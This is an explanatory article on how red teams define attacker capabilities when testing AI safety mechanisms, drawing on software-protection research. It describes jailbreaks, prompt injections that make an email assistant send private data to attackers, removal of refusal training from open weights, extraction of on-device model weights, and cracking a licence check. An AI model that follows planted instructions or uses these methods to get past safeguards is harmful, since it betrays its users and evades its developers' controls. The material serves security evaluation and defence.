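# Attacker Capability Classes for Red-Teaming AI Safety Mechanisms

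## Safety mechanisms, red-teaming and what an attacker can do

Companies that release AI systems, such as chatbots, coding agents and email assistants, build in safety mechanisms, which are parts meant to prevent harmful use or harmful behaviour. Red-teaming tests these mechanisms by attacking them. A group of testers, called the red team, acts as someone who wants the system to fail, so that the developer learns where it does.

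An attacker capability class groups attackers by what they can see, change, know and spend. Before a red-team test starts, someone has to decide which class the testers will imitate. That includes whether they can open the model's files or only type into a chat window, whether they know which filters the developer runs, and how many tries they get. The same mechanism can stop one class almost every time and barely slow another, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which class the testers imitated.

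### Where the mechanisms sit

The model at the centre of such a system is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. One safety mechanism, refusal training, adjusts these weights so that the model turns down harmful requests. Anyone who has the file can therefore try to remove the refusals by training the model further.

Other mechanisms are added around the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of the developer xAI, which lists system prompts and filters alongside safety training. System prompts are standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Filters are classifiers, separate programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden, and xAI applies them to messages or answers about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework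 for AI agents, uses the usual arrangement of one check before the request reaches the agent and another after the agent has written its response. Its input check is a language model. An attacker then has to get a request past the first check, get the model to comply, and get the answer past the second check.

Other mechanisms work at the account level, through registration, identity checks and suspension. These can be weaker than they sound, because a provider may only recommend them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that AI providers document, lists OpenAI's know-your-customer checks only as advice to businesses that build on its models, and OpenAI does not enforce them. By contrast, the catalogue also lists classifiers on Anthropic's own servers that can stop an answer from being generated.

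The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a five-step procedure for developers, makes a similar distinction. System safeguards stop attackers who already have access to a system from eliciting harmful behaviour, while access safeguards stop attackers from gaining access at all. A third type, maintenance safeguards, keeps the other two working as new attacks appear.

How much of a system's protection an attacker can remove depends on where the system runs. A hosted system runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet. An on-device system runs inside an app on the user's own phone or computer. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run as they please. Hosts can add layers of defence beyond the model's own training and usually do, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard*. With open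 weights, however, an attacker can interfere directly with the running model.

*Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. To simulate how a motivated person could engage with each model, the firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally with no safety classifiers. The ranking therefore compares hosted models, with whatever filters their developers run, to bare weights. This represents fairly well what an attacker would face, but it is a poor guide to which developer did better refusal training.

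### An example assistant

As a hypothetical example of these distinctions, a company trains an assistant that answers questions and can read web pages and documents for its users. The company has given the model refusal training and built an input classifier, which checks each message before the model receives it, and an output classifier, which checks each answer before the user sees it. It offers the assistant in three forms.

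| | Hosted service | Phone app | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | The company's servers | The user's phone, offline | Any machine the downloader chooses |
| Refusal training | In weights that users never receive | In weights inside the app's files | In weights that the downloader holds |
| Input and output classifiers | On the company's servers | Inside the app's files | A separate, optional download |
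| Account controls | The company can suspend a user | None after installation | None |

A jailbreak is an input from a user of the hosted service, worded so that the assistant gives help the company forbids. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* similarly describes jailbreak attempts as "deliberate efforts by users to bypass safety guardrails".

A prompt injection occurs when an assistant follows instructions that a third party has planted in, for example, a web page that an innocent user asked it to summarise. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives a typical example, in which an instruction in an email, web page or code repository tricks the model into uploading private data to an outside server. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

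The term "prompt injection" is used in different ways, which causes some confusion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applies it to abnormally formatted prompts that get a model to disregard earlier instructions, even if no third party is involved. Below, the term refers only to instructions that a third party plants.

### Red-teaming and the threat model

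*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to the US military of the 1960s, whose "red team" represented the Soviet Union. The paper also compares six AI red-teaming exercises and finds little agreement on what the activity involves. The exercises' findings depended on who took part and what resources they had. Crowdworkers on a time limit tended to focus on risks for which harmful answers were easy to get, while experts explored other risks in more detail. The paper proposes a question bank that includes whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's.

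The question of what an attacker can do matters most when the aim is to find out whether a defence holds. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists stress-testing mitigations as an aim, alongside discovering new risks. Testers can look for new risks without a particular attacker in mind, but to stress-test a classifier they need to imitate an attacker with defined capabilities, because hardly any classifier would hold against someone who could delete it.

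A threat model specifies who attacks, with what goal and capabilities, and under what assumptions. CSET calls it the core design feature of a red-teaming exercise, one that influences every other choice, and uses a bank vault as an example. A bank worried about cat burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope. If it is worried instead about a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it gives the team personnel files, because lockpicks wouldn't help and might give the team away. If the bank tests the vault only against burglars and it holds, the bank still hasn't learned whether a smooth talker could get in, and it may well have a false sense of security.

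CSET describes two AI cases that call for different testers, different ideas of harm and different fixes. In one, a company's assistant can read and send email, and attackers who know something about the system hide instructions that make it send them private data. The assistant should ignore such instructions. In the other, which involves no attacker, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to ordinary users, who then rely on it in court. The chatbot should point people to proper legal sources instead.

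A red team that chooses its software before defining an attacker has probably chosen the attacker too. The CSET analysis covers 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which can run tests against a model directly, and finds that a tool's technical features amount to a built-in threat model. NVIDIA's Garak, for instance, runs a ready-made set of prompts and leaves little room to change the attacker. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, lets a team build nearly any test, but the team must bring its own data and write its own code.

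Microsoft's red team works from a more explicit scheme, which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe. It has five parts:

- the System under test;
- the Actor whom the testers imitate;
- the Tactics, Techniques and Procedures, meaning the stages of the attack, the methods used and the steps to reproduce it;
- the Weakness that makes the attack possible;
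- the Impact that follows.

In their example, an assistant summarises email. The Actor is a scammer who sends a message with a hidden instruction to output a malicious link. The Weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the data they process. The Impact might be stolen data or malware on the victim's computer. The Actor can also be an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident.

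Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the potential impact of an attack and working backwards to the paths an adversary could take to cause it. They also warn against testing the model alone, because a weakness found there may not carry over to the product built around it, and the product can have other weaknesses. Much academic work assumes an attacker who can use the model's weights to compute how to alter an input to get a chosen output. Most commercial systems don't expose their weights, and in Microsoft's experience simple hand-written attacks often work just as well.

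The scheme gives less detail about the attacker's capability. A case study on jailbreaking an image-reading model lists the Actor only as "adversarial user", and another on automated scams lists only "scammer". Both put the attacker's access under the techniques. None of the five parts has a fixed place for how many tries the attacker gets, what they know about the defences, or how much they can pay, although the meaning of a measured success rate depends on these details.

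### When two success rates can be compared

Red-teaming exercises usually report the attack success rate as their main result. This can be the share of attempts that work or the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches at least once, and the two can differ enormously. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison in which one jailbreak method reached 89% of its goals on a Llama 2 model and a rival method reached 31%. The first method had sampled 392 responses per goal and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the rival had sampled only one response per goal.

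If a single try works with probability *p*, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, the chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake of comparing success rates measured over different numbers of tries to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

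They then tried the crudest attack available, which was to send 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model unaltered, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures don't line up exactly, but patience seems to have done much of the work that readers would credit to ingenuity. (Some of the requests were also barely harmful to begin with, which inflates both numbers.)

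As a remedy, Chouldechova and colleagues propose a threat model with three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of attack goals, and the conditions, which include the attacker's constraints, resources and information. Together, these parts define the probability that a success rate estimates. If the attacker's resources change, the success rate estimates a different probability, even if the model and the list of goals stay the same.

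In an example from OpenAI, human red-teamers and GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, tried prompt injections on GPT-5.1 in the same set of scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. With only the human result, GPT-5.1 would have seemed fairly robust.

A stronger attacker can change which model a buyer would judge safest, because attack success rates don't rise by the same factor for every model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports on tests of 15 hosted models, first with single messages, then with attacks spread over a conversation. The share of successful attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate in the single-message tests but the lowest of all in the conversation tests, at about 8%.

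Stating the number of attempts makes a break rate more useful, but a one-attempt rate isn't enough to work out what a hundred attempts would achieve. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of breaking misuse safeguards within one attempt, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. If every request had the same 1.4% chance on each independent attempt, the chance of a break within a hundred attempts would be about 75%. If a few requests always succeeded and the rest never did, it would still be 1.4%.

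A comparison between systems requires equal attacker capabilities, but that isn't enough, because the judge that scores the answers also makes mistakes and may make different ones on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates average 46% and 60%. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models and deployments.

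### Two meanings of "static" and "dynamic"

Two research communities use "static" and "dynamic" to mean different things. In software security, *Cryptic Bytes* (2024), a study of disguised web programs, defines static analysis as examining a program without executing it and dynamic analysis as observing it during execution. *DynaMO* (2024) applies these terms to AI models inside phone apps. Disguising only the stored model defends against static analysis but leaves exposed the information that the model generates at runtime.

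People who test chatbots usually call an attack static or dynamic depending on whether the attacker adapts. Timm and colleagues call a method dynamic if it repeatedly queries the target and changes the attack according to the outcome. They count all other methods as static, including an attack that another AI model rewrites once without seeing the target's reply, and a conversation of several turns if the attacker scripted the follow-ups beforehand.

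An attack can be static in one sense and dynamic in the other. Sending 500 prompts to the example assistant's hosted service is dynamic in the security sense, because it runs the system 500 times, but static in the chatbot sense, because the prompts are fixed in advance. Examining the phone app's files without running the assistant, and changing approach at each new layer of protection, is static in the security sense but dynamic in the chatbot sense.

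In this section, "static" and "dynamic" refer only to whether the system runs. A static-only attacker examines or alters stored files (code, weights, settings) without running them. A dynamic-only attacker only runs the system and observes or manipulates it while it runs. A hybrid attacker does both and uses the results of each to advance the other. Separate terms describe whether attacks change in response to the defence. A fixed attack list contains attacks that are chosen in advance and never changed in response to the defence, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defence's design or behaviour. "Adaptive" is slightly broader than what Timm and colleagues call dynamic, because it includes an attacker who studies a description of the classifiers and writes a single attack to suit them.

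### Six ways in which attackers differ

Attackers of the example assistant can differ along six axes. The first is whether they run the system. The second is possession. A user of the hosted service has only a connection to it, while the owner of the phone holds the model and controls the machine it runs on, which software-protection researchers call a man-at-the-end position. The third, separate from possession, is knowledge of the system's internals, which can be full (white-box), partial (grey-box) or absent (black-box). An outsider who has read a leaked design document may know a good deal about a service they can only query. The fourth is adaptation, meaning whether the attacker sends a fixed list or learns from each refusal. The fifth is position. The attacker may be a user typing into the assistant, a stranger who plants text on a page it will read, or a supplier who tampers with a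 component before the company installs it. The sixth is effort, meaning the skill, time and money that an attack takes.

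## Static-only, dynamic-only and hybrid attackers in software protection

Software protection is the branch of security that deals with people who attack programs on computers they control. *A Taxonomy of Software Integrity Protection Techniques*, by Ahmadvand, Pretschner and Kelbert, contrasts these man-at-the-end attackers with the better-known man-in-the-middle attackers. A man-in-the-middle attacker intercepts messages on a network, a problem that secure communication protocols largely solve. A man-at-the-end attacker has full control over the machine that receives and decrypts the messages. Typical examples are players who cheat in games and customers who disable a licence check.

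Ahmadvand and colleagues use a media rental service as their example. The vendor's server encrypts a film and sends it to a player on the customer's computer. The player decrypts the film, counts the viewings and stops when the rental runs out. To show the film, the player must have the key and the film on a machine the customer controls. It decrypts only a fragment at a time, so the whole film is never in memory at once, but a patient customer can collect the fragments. The customer could also look for the key, reset the count of viewings, or change the licence check so that it always passes.

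Ahmadvand and colleagues distinguish between a program on disk, in memory and in execution. An attacker can alter the files on disk, change data such as the viewing count in memory, or divert the program from one instruction to another during execution, but only a hybrid attacker can do all three.

Vendors respond with obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but is harder to understand. They don't expect it to last forever. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (Kochberger, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as making the attacker's return on investment negative. For example, a video player's protection succeeds if breaking it takes longer than the film stays valuable. The main thing to measure is therefore the attacker's effort, which security certification schemes grade in points.

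### What reading and running a program can reveal

A static analyst examines the whole program, including parts that almost never run. No general procedure can work out exactly what every program will do, so an analysis guaranteed to miss nothing will also report behaviour that never occurs. Schrittwieser, Katzenbeisser and colleagues (2016), in *Protecting Software through Obfuscation*, describe this as a trade-off between precision and computation, because an analyst can remove these false results only by using more computation.

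Many obfuscations make that trade worse. Control-flow flattening cuts a program into blocks and routes them all through a central dispatcher, which picks the next block. In a simple static analysis, almost any block then seems able to follow any other. An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the developer knows (for example, that it is always true) but an analyst struggles to work out. The developer can fill the branch that never runs with junk code, which the analyst still has to study.

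Other information is absent from the files because a program can build a key from data it collects at startup, or rewrite its own instructions as it runs. Schrittwieser and colleagues knew of no static tool that could reliably handle such self-modifying code.

A dynamic analyst observes what a program actually does when it runs. Junk branches that never execute drop out, and a disguised key must usually appear in usable form at some point. But each run covers only one path, so a malicious program that acts only under a rare condition can look harmless in every test. Analysts use tools that generate varied inputs or calculate which input would lead down a given path, but a program with loops can have infinitely many paths. Analysts can also force a branch by changing values in memory, but this may put the program into a state it would never reach by itself. Some programs detect the debugger,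 the tool an analyst uses to pause and inspect them, and stop running normally.

In the film player, a static analyst might find every licence check but not a key that arrives from the server. A dynamic analyst might capture the key during playback but miss a check that runs only on the last day of the rental.

### Four kinds of analysis and four aims

Schrittwieser and colleagues reviewed how well obfuscations stand up to different analysts. They sort the methods into four kinds:

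- pattern matching, which searches the program's bytes for known sequences without considering what they mean;
- automated static analysis, which reasons about what the code would do;
- automated dynamic analysis, which runs the code and records its behaviour;
- human-assisted analysis, in which a skilled person uses tools of any kind.

They pair these with four aims, illustrated with a program that contains a secret key and its own cipher. The analyst may want to find data (the key), find code (where the cipher starts), extract code (to reuse the cipher in another program) or understand code (how the cipher works). An analyst can extract code without understanding it. People have broken copy protection by moving a decryption routine into a counterfeit player that ignores the usage rules.

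Pairing the four kinds of analysis with the four attacker aims gives 16 combinations, and the survey covers 14 of them. It leaves out pattern matching for code extraction, because any nontrivial extraction needs static analysis to trace the code's dependencies. It also leaves out pattern matching for understanding code, because the method is poorly suited to that aim.

The table simplifies what Schrittwieser and colleagues concluded about the main groups of protections.

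| Protection | Pattern matching | Automated static | Automated dynamic | Human-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing data in disguised form | Holds against simple patterns | Raises the cost or holds | Little effect, since the program restores the data | Little effect in most cases |
| Rewriting code before release (flattening, junk code) | Raises the cost | Raises the cost, sometimes a lot | Little effect on finding code, more on extracting it | Slows the analyst at most |
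| Packing (code stays compressed or encrypted until it runs) | Hides particular functions | Raises the cost or holds | Raises the cost of finding code, fails against extraction | Little effect |
| Virtualization (code for an invented processor) | Hides particular functions | Raises the cost of finding code, blocks extraction | Raises the cost of finding code, blocks extraction | Slows the analyst |
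| Tying the program to a hardware token or a particular environment | Hides particular functions | Raises the cost or holds | Raises the cost while the token is missing | Strong while the analyst lacks the token |

White-box cryptography is an exception to the rule that disguised data reappears at run time, because it mixes the key into the cipher itself, so the key never appears separately. This makes extraction considerably harder, but analysts had broken every published version by 2016.

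The last column of the table is the least encouraging for vendors. Schrittwieser and colleagues conclude that a person with enough time and patience can defeat any obfuscation that relies on software alone, citing Skype and Dropbox, whose heavily obfuscated programs analysts reverse-engineered. Obfuscation works much better against analysts who have little time. An antivirus company that receives hundreds of thousands of samples a day has to use quick methods, so obfuscation remains popular with malware writers.

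The ratings come from a literature review, or from the authors' judgement where they found no published test. They also rate each protection in isolation, although commercial products usually combine several. Some ratings are now out of date. The survey treats scrambled variable and function names as something automated static analysis can't fully restore. But according to *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (De Sutter, 2025), machine learning can now reconstruct names that are useful to a human analyst, even if they aren't the originals.

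Schrittwieser and colleagues do not give hybrid methods their own category in their survey. They classify an analysis with several stages by its first stage, and one that blends static and dynamic elements by the kind it resembles most. For example, a method by Udupa and colleagues records some runs of a program and then uses static analysis to add branches that the runs may have missed. The survey discusses this method under automated dynamic analysis, although a dynamic-only attacker could not carry it out.

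The survey's dynamic column therefore overrates dynamic-only attackers in places. Its human column is an imperfect measure of hybrid attack because it combines the effects of the analyst's skill and freedom to switch between methods. To measure how much switching contributes, a red team would need equally skilled people in all three classes.

### Ordering the classes by what they permit

The classes can be compared exactly once the target system, the attacker's goal and the budget are fixed. A class *A* is a set of permitted actions, and an attack in *A* is any plan that uses only those actions and stays within the budget. *V*(*A*) is the highest probability of reaching the goal among all attacks in *A* (strictly, the least upper bound of those probabilities, since there may be no single best attack).

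Suppose that *B* permits everything *A* permits, and perhaps more, so that *A* ⊆ *B*. Every attack in *A* is then also an attack in *B*. The best attack in *B* can't do worse than the best attack in *A*, because the attacker could simply use the latter. Hence

*V*(*A*) ≤ *V*(*B*).

Let *S* be the static-only actions, *D* the dynamic-only actions and *H* the hybrid actions, which include both. Then *S* ⊆ *H* and *D* ⊆ *H*, so

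*V*(*H*) ≥ max(*V*(*S*), *V*(*D*)).

A hybrid attacker does at least as well as the better of the static-only and dynamic-only attackers. Neither *S* nor *D* contains the other, so which of those two attackers does better depends on the system and the goal.

The inequality compares the best possible attacks, which a real team may not find. A hybrid team can score lower than a dynamic-only team because it is less skilled or wastes time reading code. A smaller budget could also lower its score, but the inequality assumes that the budget is fixed. A team's true success rate is a lower bound on *V* for its class, so a failed static-only test gives no upper bound on how well a hybrid attacker could do. If a developer could show that *V*(*H*) is low, however, *V* would also have to be low for static-only and dynamic-only attackers, and no further tests would be needed.

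### A case in which only the hybrid attacker succeeds

A hybrid attacker can succeed every time at a task where static-only and dynamic-only attackers always fail. Suppose a vendor sells a game whose main code and licence check are in the same encrypted component. At every launch the game fetches a key from the vendor's server, decrypts the component in memory and runs it. The key is never in the stored files. An attacker who has bought one copy wants to make an altered copy that runs on any computer without a licence.

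The static-only attacker has an encrypted block but no key. Deleting the block would remove both the licence check and the game. The dynamic-only attacker can run the purchased copy and switch off the check in memory, but that change is lost when the game closes, and the files stay unchanged. Both attackers fail, so *V*(*S*) and *V*(*D*) are practically zero.

The hybrid attacker saves the component from memory after the game has decrypted it, changes the check in the saved copy and builds the altered game around that copy. If the vendor has no other protection, *V*(*H*) is close to 1, because running the game gives the attacker readable code and editing the files makes the change permanent. Capturing code this way is routine. The survey by Schrittwieser and colleagues describes several tools that automatically recover a packed program by running it and monitoring its memory.

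The result depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the protection. Someone who only wants to keep playing on their own computer could switch off the check at each launch, so the dynamic-only class would be enough. If the vendor had left the key in the files, a static-only attacker could in principle work through the decryption routine without launching the game.

### What the impossibility result rules out

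With an ideal obfuscator, someone holding the obfuscated program could learn only what they could learn by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They constructed programs with a secret that an attacker can extract from any working version, however scrambled, but cannot feasibly learn from queries alone.

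The theorem rules out only a perfect obfuscation method that works on all programs, though people often summarise it as "perfect obfuscation is impossible". Schrittwieser and colleagues mention positive results for very restricted cases such as point functions, which give one answer for a single secret input and another for all other inputs, much like a password check. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular commercial program or obfuscated neural network is easy to break, or how long an attack would take, which is what most vendors want to know.

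It also leaves room for weaker guarantees. Indistinguishability obfuscation requires only that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Garg and colleagues published the first general-purpose candidate in 2013. A decade later, Kochberger and colleagues still judged such cryptographic methods far from ready for widespread use. In practice, vendors rely on obfuscation without a proof, so evidence of how long it lasts has to come from people who try to break it.

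### How people attack protected programs

Professional attackers rarely let researchers watch them, so Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the behaviour of hackers while performing attack tasks*, studied the written reports of three teams of professional security testers. Each team spent 30 days working full time on a different Android application: a media player, a licence manager or a generator of one-time passwords. The applications ranged from about 6,500 to 338,000 lines of code, and each combined several protections. Seven researchers annotated the reports independently and then agreed on a shared set of concepts.

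The teams mostly used analysis to narrow down the code they had to examine. They searched the files for revealing text and watched when the program read or wrote data, because such operations often happen close to what the vendor wants to protect. From this they formed a hypothesis about the protection, tested it, estimated the effort of each possible next step and chose the easiest. According to one annotation on the password generator, a team combined static analysis with code injected at run time to get a cryptographic key.

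The teams usually removed a protection completely only as a last resort. They preferred to tamper with the running program so that the protection no longer mattered, or to capture code after the program had decrypted it.

Testers who were free to mix methods didn't always do so. De Sutter, who co-wrote the study, reports that when the most experienced testers were after a cryptographic key, they used only dynamic techniques from the start because they assumed the protections would make static analysis too hard. In the notation above, these were hybrid attackers who judged that their best plan was in *D*. A red team that imitates professionals should therefore permit both kinds of action and let the testers choose.

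Ceccato and colleagues also published eight small protected programs and offered €200 for the first break of each. One amateur broke five, and nobody else broke any. The amateur worked largely by hand and bypassed protections where possible, whereas the professionals put effort into tools that would make their attacks repeatable. The difference in program size probably explains part of this, since automation is hardly worth the effort on a program of a hundred lines.

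The three programs that survived each kept part of their protection on a server, either by downloading code during the run or by having the server check the input. The descriptions of the five broken programs mention no such arrangement. This fits the idea that a man-at-the-end attacker has trouble with protection that isn't on a machine they control, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one person, who also reported trouble with a networking library and blamed their own device for it. Ceccato and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to generalise from.

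Experiments with students give more reliable numbers, but for easier tasks. In *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs*, Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025) gave 152 Master's students 70 minutes per task to find and fix a planted bug in small obfuscated programs. The students had the source code and could run it, so they were hybrid attackers, though most had little experience of reverse engineering. Some programs had one of two variants of control-flow flattening, and others had both.

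Using both variants cut the odds of success more than fivefold compared with the weaker variant alone, and almost threefold compared with the stronger one. But students who succeeded took only about six minutes (14%) longer against the double layer. The experiment had a time limit, and some of the students who failed might have succeeded in two hours, so the results don't show whether layering stops attackers or only delays them.

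### Why measurements of protection are weak

Studies with human attackers are unusual in this field. Kochberger and colleagues examined 572 papers on obfuscation and its analysis, recording 113 aspects of how each paper evaluated its methods. Only 20 (3.5%) present experiments in which people perform tasks. They found no universally accepted way to measure the strength of a protection and identified nine challenges that threaten the validity, reproducibility or interpretation of results. De Sutter, a co-author, notes that researchers measure a protection's overhead, such as running time, much more often than its strength.

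De Sutter attributes part of the problem to the vocabulary. In 1997 and 1998, Collberg, Thomborson and Low proposed judging an obfuscation by its potency (how much it confuses a human reader), resilience (how well it withstands automatic removal), stealth (how well it blends in with the original code) and cost. They calculated potency by dividing the code's complexity score after obfuscation by its score before. But a developer can raise this ratio with junk code that any analyst would spot at once. Resilience concerns tools that undo an obfuscation, but real attackers often bypass the obfuscation without undoing it. Neither potency nor resilience depends on the attacker's goal.

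Under a 2009 definition, an obfuscation is potent with respect to a specific secret and a set of analyses if it makes at least one of the analyses harder and none easier. De Sutter objects with the example of an obfuscation that slows one analysis from 2 seconds to 8 and speeds up another from 10 seconds to 5. The definition doesn't count this as potent because the second analysis became easier. But an attacker who has both tools and picks the faster one now needs 5 seconds instead of 2, so the obfuscation has helped the defender.

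De Sutter's replacement starts from whole attack strategies and uses eight criteria:

- relevance: whether the attacks, programs and measurements in the test resemble real ones;
- effectiveness: how much the protection hampers standard attacks, meaning those an attacker would try without knowing which protections are present;
- robustness: how much better an attack does if someone designs it for this protection, and how much work that preparation takes;
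- concealment: how hard it is to discover that a protection is present, where it is, and anything else that would help in planning an attack;
- stubbornness: how hard it is to undo the protection once the attacker knows what to change;
- sensitivity: how much the results vary with the program, the tools and the settings;
- predictability: how well a developer can foresee that variation;
- cost: the burden on the program's performance and on its development.

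Researchers who can't show that they used realistic attacks should claim only "efficacy", a term De Sutter reserves for results under laboratory conditions. Under the framework, researchers should also test a protection on top of the others a vendor would normally use, because its added value may differ from its value alone.

Separating effectiveness from robustness is especially useful for a red team, because a protection can stop every standard tool and still fail against someone who recognises it and prepares for it. This attacker may have the same access to the program as one who relies on standard tools, and differ only in what they know about its defences.

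De Sutter does not offer a single score for ranking protections, and expects researchers to assess several of the criteria more by argument than by measurement. A standard set of attack tools would make results easier to compare, but De Sutter doubts such a set could ever be complete, because attackers customise their tools and change strategy as they learn.

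## Attackers who hold the model: phone apps and downloadable weights

The owner of a phone that runs the example assistant holds its weights and classifiers in a usable form, much like the customer with the rented film. People who download a model's weights have even more freedom because the developer gives them the model without an app around it. The three attacker classes from software protection apply most directly to these two deployments.

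### Hiding a model inside an app

TensorFlow Lite (TFLite) is the most widely used software for running AI models on phones. A TFLite model file contains the weights and a graph of operators, the calculations that make up the network's layers. Someone who unpacks an app that contains the model can find this file and read it with public tools. Many attacks depend on gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output. TFLite doesn't calculate them, but this is only a minor obstacle because attackers can copy the structure and weights into a format that supports gradients.

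*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that disguises both the model file and the library of code that runs it. The tool gives the operators random names, moves the weights from the model file into the library, misstates the network's structure, and adds false connections and extra layers that do nothing. The disguised model takes about 20% more storage and gives the same answers. The obfuscation is static, and the library still needs the true weights whenever the model runs.

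Six of the seven researchers then attacked models they had protected this way. *DynaMO* describes their program, DLModelExplorer, which records the weights as the library loads them into memory and exposes the decoys by testing which operators affect the result. They ran it on ten models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin cancer classifier from Android apps. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model and extracted 98.76% of the weights on average.

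They also considered a "half-dynamic" method from the MindSpore platform, in which the model computes correctly only if it receives extra inputs at run time. This adds little protection, because the app has to supply those inputs and an attacker can find them by unpacking the app.

The study presents DLModelExplorer as a dynamic attack, but it assumes a hybrid attacker, who first unpacks the app and reads the operators' names from the model file, then uses those names to find the right functions to watch in the running library. The study doesn't test how well a dynamic-only attacker would do without the files, so its results show only that static obfuscation fails against a hybrid one.

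### Keeping the true weights out of memory

The team's own defence, also called DynaMO, alters the weights that the library uses at run time. It scales the weights of one layer and reverses the effect in a later layer. For two layers with no other operation between them, the original calculation is

*y* = *W*₂(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂.

DynaMO multiplies *W*₁ and *b*₁ by a random number *a*, and divides *W*₂ by *a*. The output stays the same, because

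(1/*a*)*W*₂(*aW*₁*x* + *ab*₁) + *b*₂ = *y*.

Many networks have a step between layers that sets negative values to zero. Scaling by a positive number has the same effect before or after this step. Some networks also cap large values. For these, DynaMO uses a scaling factor *a* between 0 and 1 and applies the cap again after reversing the scaling.

DynaMO hides the correction in the weights of another layer, which it picks at random from the eligible ones. If the correction were a visible step right after the scaled layer, an attacker could read *a* from it. DynaMO also includes the decoy operators in the scaling, so removing one changes the answer.

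The table gives averages over the ten models, from the study's results tables (its introduction has slightly different figures).

| What DLModelExplorer recovered | Static obfuscation | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights extracted correctly | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Operators correctly sorted into real and decoy | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Operators whose function it identified | 98.39% | 57.60% |
| Similarity of the recovered structure to the original (maximum 1) | 0.98 | 0.58 |

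The 60% in the second row overstates the attacker's success, because DLModelExplorer recognised only 0.5% of the decoys and labelled almost everything as real. The overhead for the app was small. On a phone, 1,000 inputs took 74.8 seconds on average, compared with 73.9 for unprotected models. Memory use rose from 58.4 to 74.8 megabytes, but static obfuscation alone raised it to 72.8.

These results probably overstate the protection, because the researchers had built DLModelExplorer to defeat the older obfuscation and didn't redesign it for DynaMO. In De Sutter's terms, they measured DynaMO's effectiveness against an existing attack but not its robustness against an attacker who prepares for it.

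The other reason is that they count a scaled weight as wrong because it differs from the original. But the app uses the scaled weights, and a network that keeps all of them gives the same answers. A thief who wants a working copy may not care about the original values. The thief would still have to work out what each operator does, which DLModelExplorer often failed to do.

### Later work and trusted hardware

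*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, divides model obfuscation into software-level and hardware-level concealment. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) presents a software-level method that transforms a model's parameters and then moves them from the model file into the compiled library, leaving only the network's layout in the file. Anyone who wants the parameters has to reverse-engineer the library, which makes static analysis much harder. The move adds little protection against someone who watches the library run, so protection then depends on how well the earlier transformation disguises the values.

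Hardware can change the attacker's position more fundamentally by putting part of the device out of reach. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that hides its code and data from the rest of the device, including the operating system. The phone's owner is then no longer a man-at-the-end attacker in the full sense. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, lists a 2022 defence against weight theft that degrades the model under an enclave's control.

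Large models run slowly inside enclaves, so newer designs also use the graphics processor, which is fast but exposed. *MirageNet* (2026), designed for devices with both, shuffles the channels of an image model's layers, subtracts a mixture of random filters from the real ones and adds fake filters to make the exposed weights misleading. A threat model for such a system has to specify whether the attacker can break the enclave. The threat model also has to fit the phones in use. DynaMO avoids special hardware because Android can't guarantee it to millions of apps.

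Run-time extraction doesn't always work as well as it did for DLModelExplorer. According to *THEMIS* (2025), earlier attempts to extract encrypted models from memory produced only fragments. THEMIS adds watermarks, which help owners prove that a copy is theirs but don't stop a thief from running it.

### Stealing a model and disabling its safety mechanism

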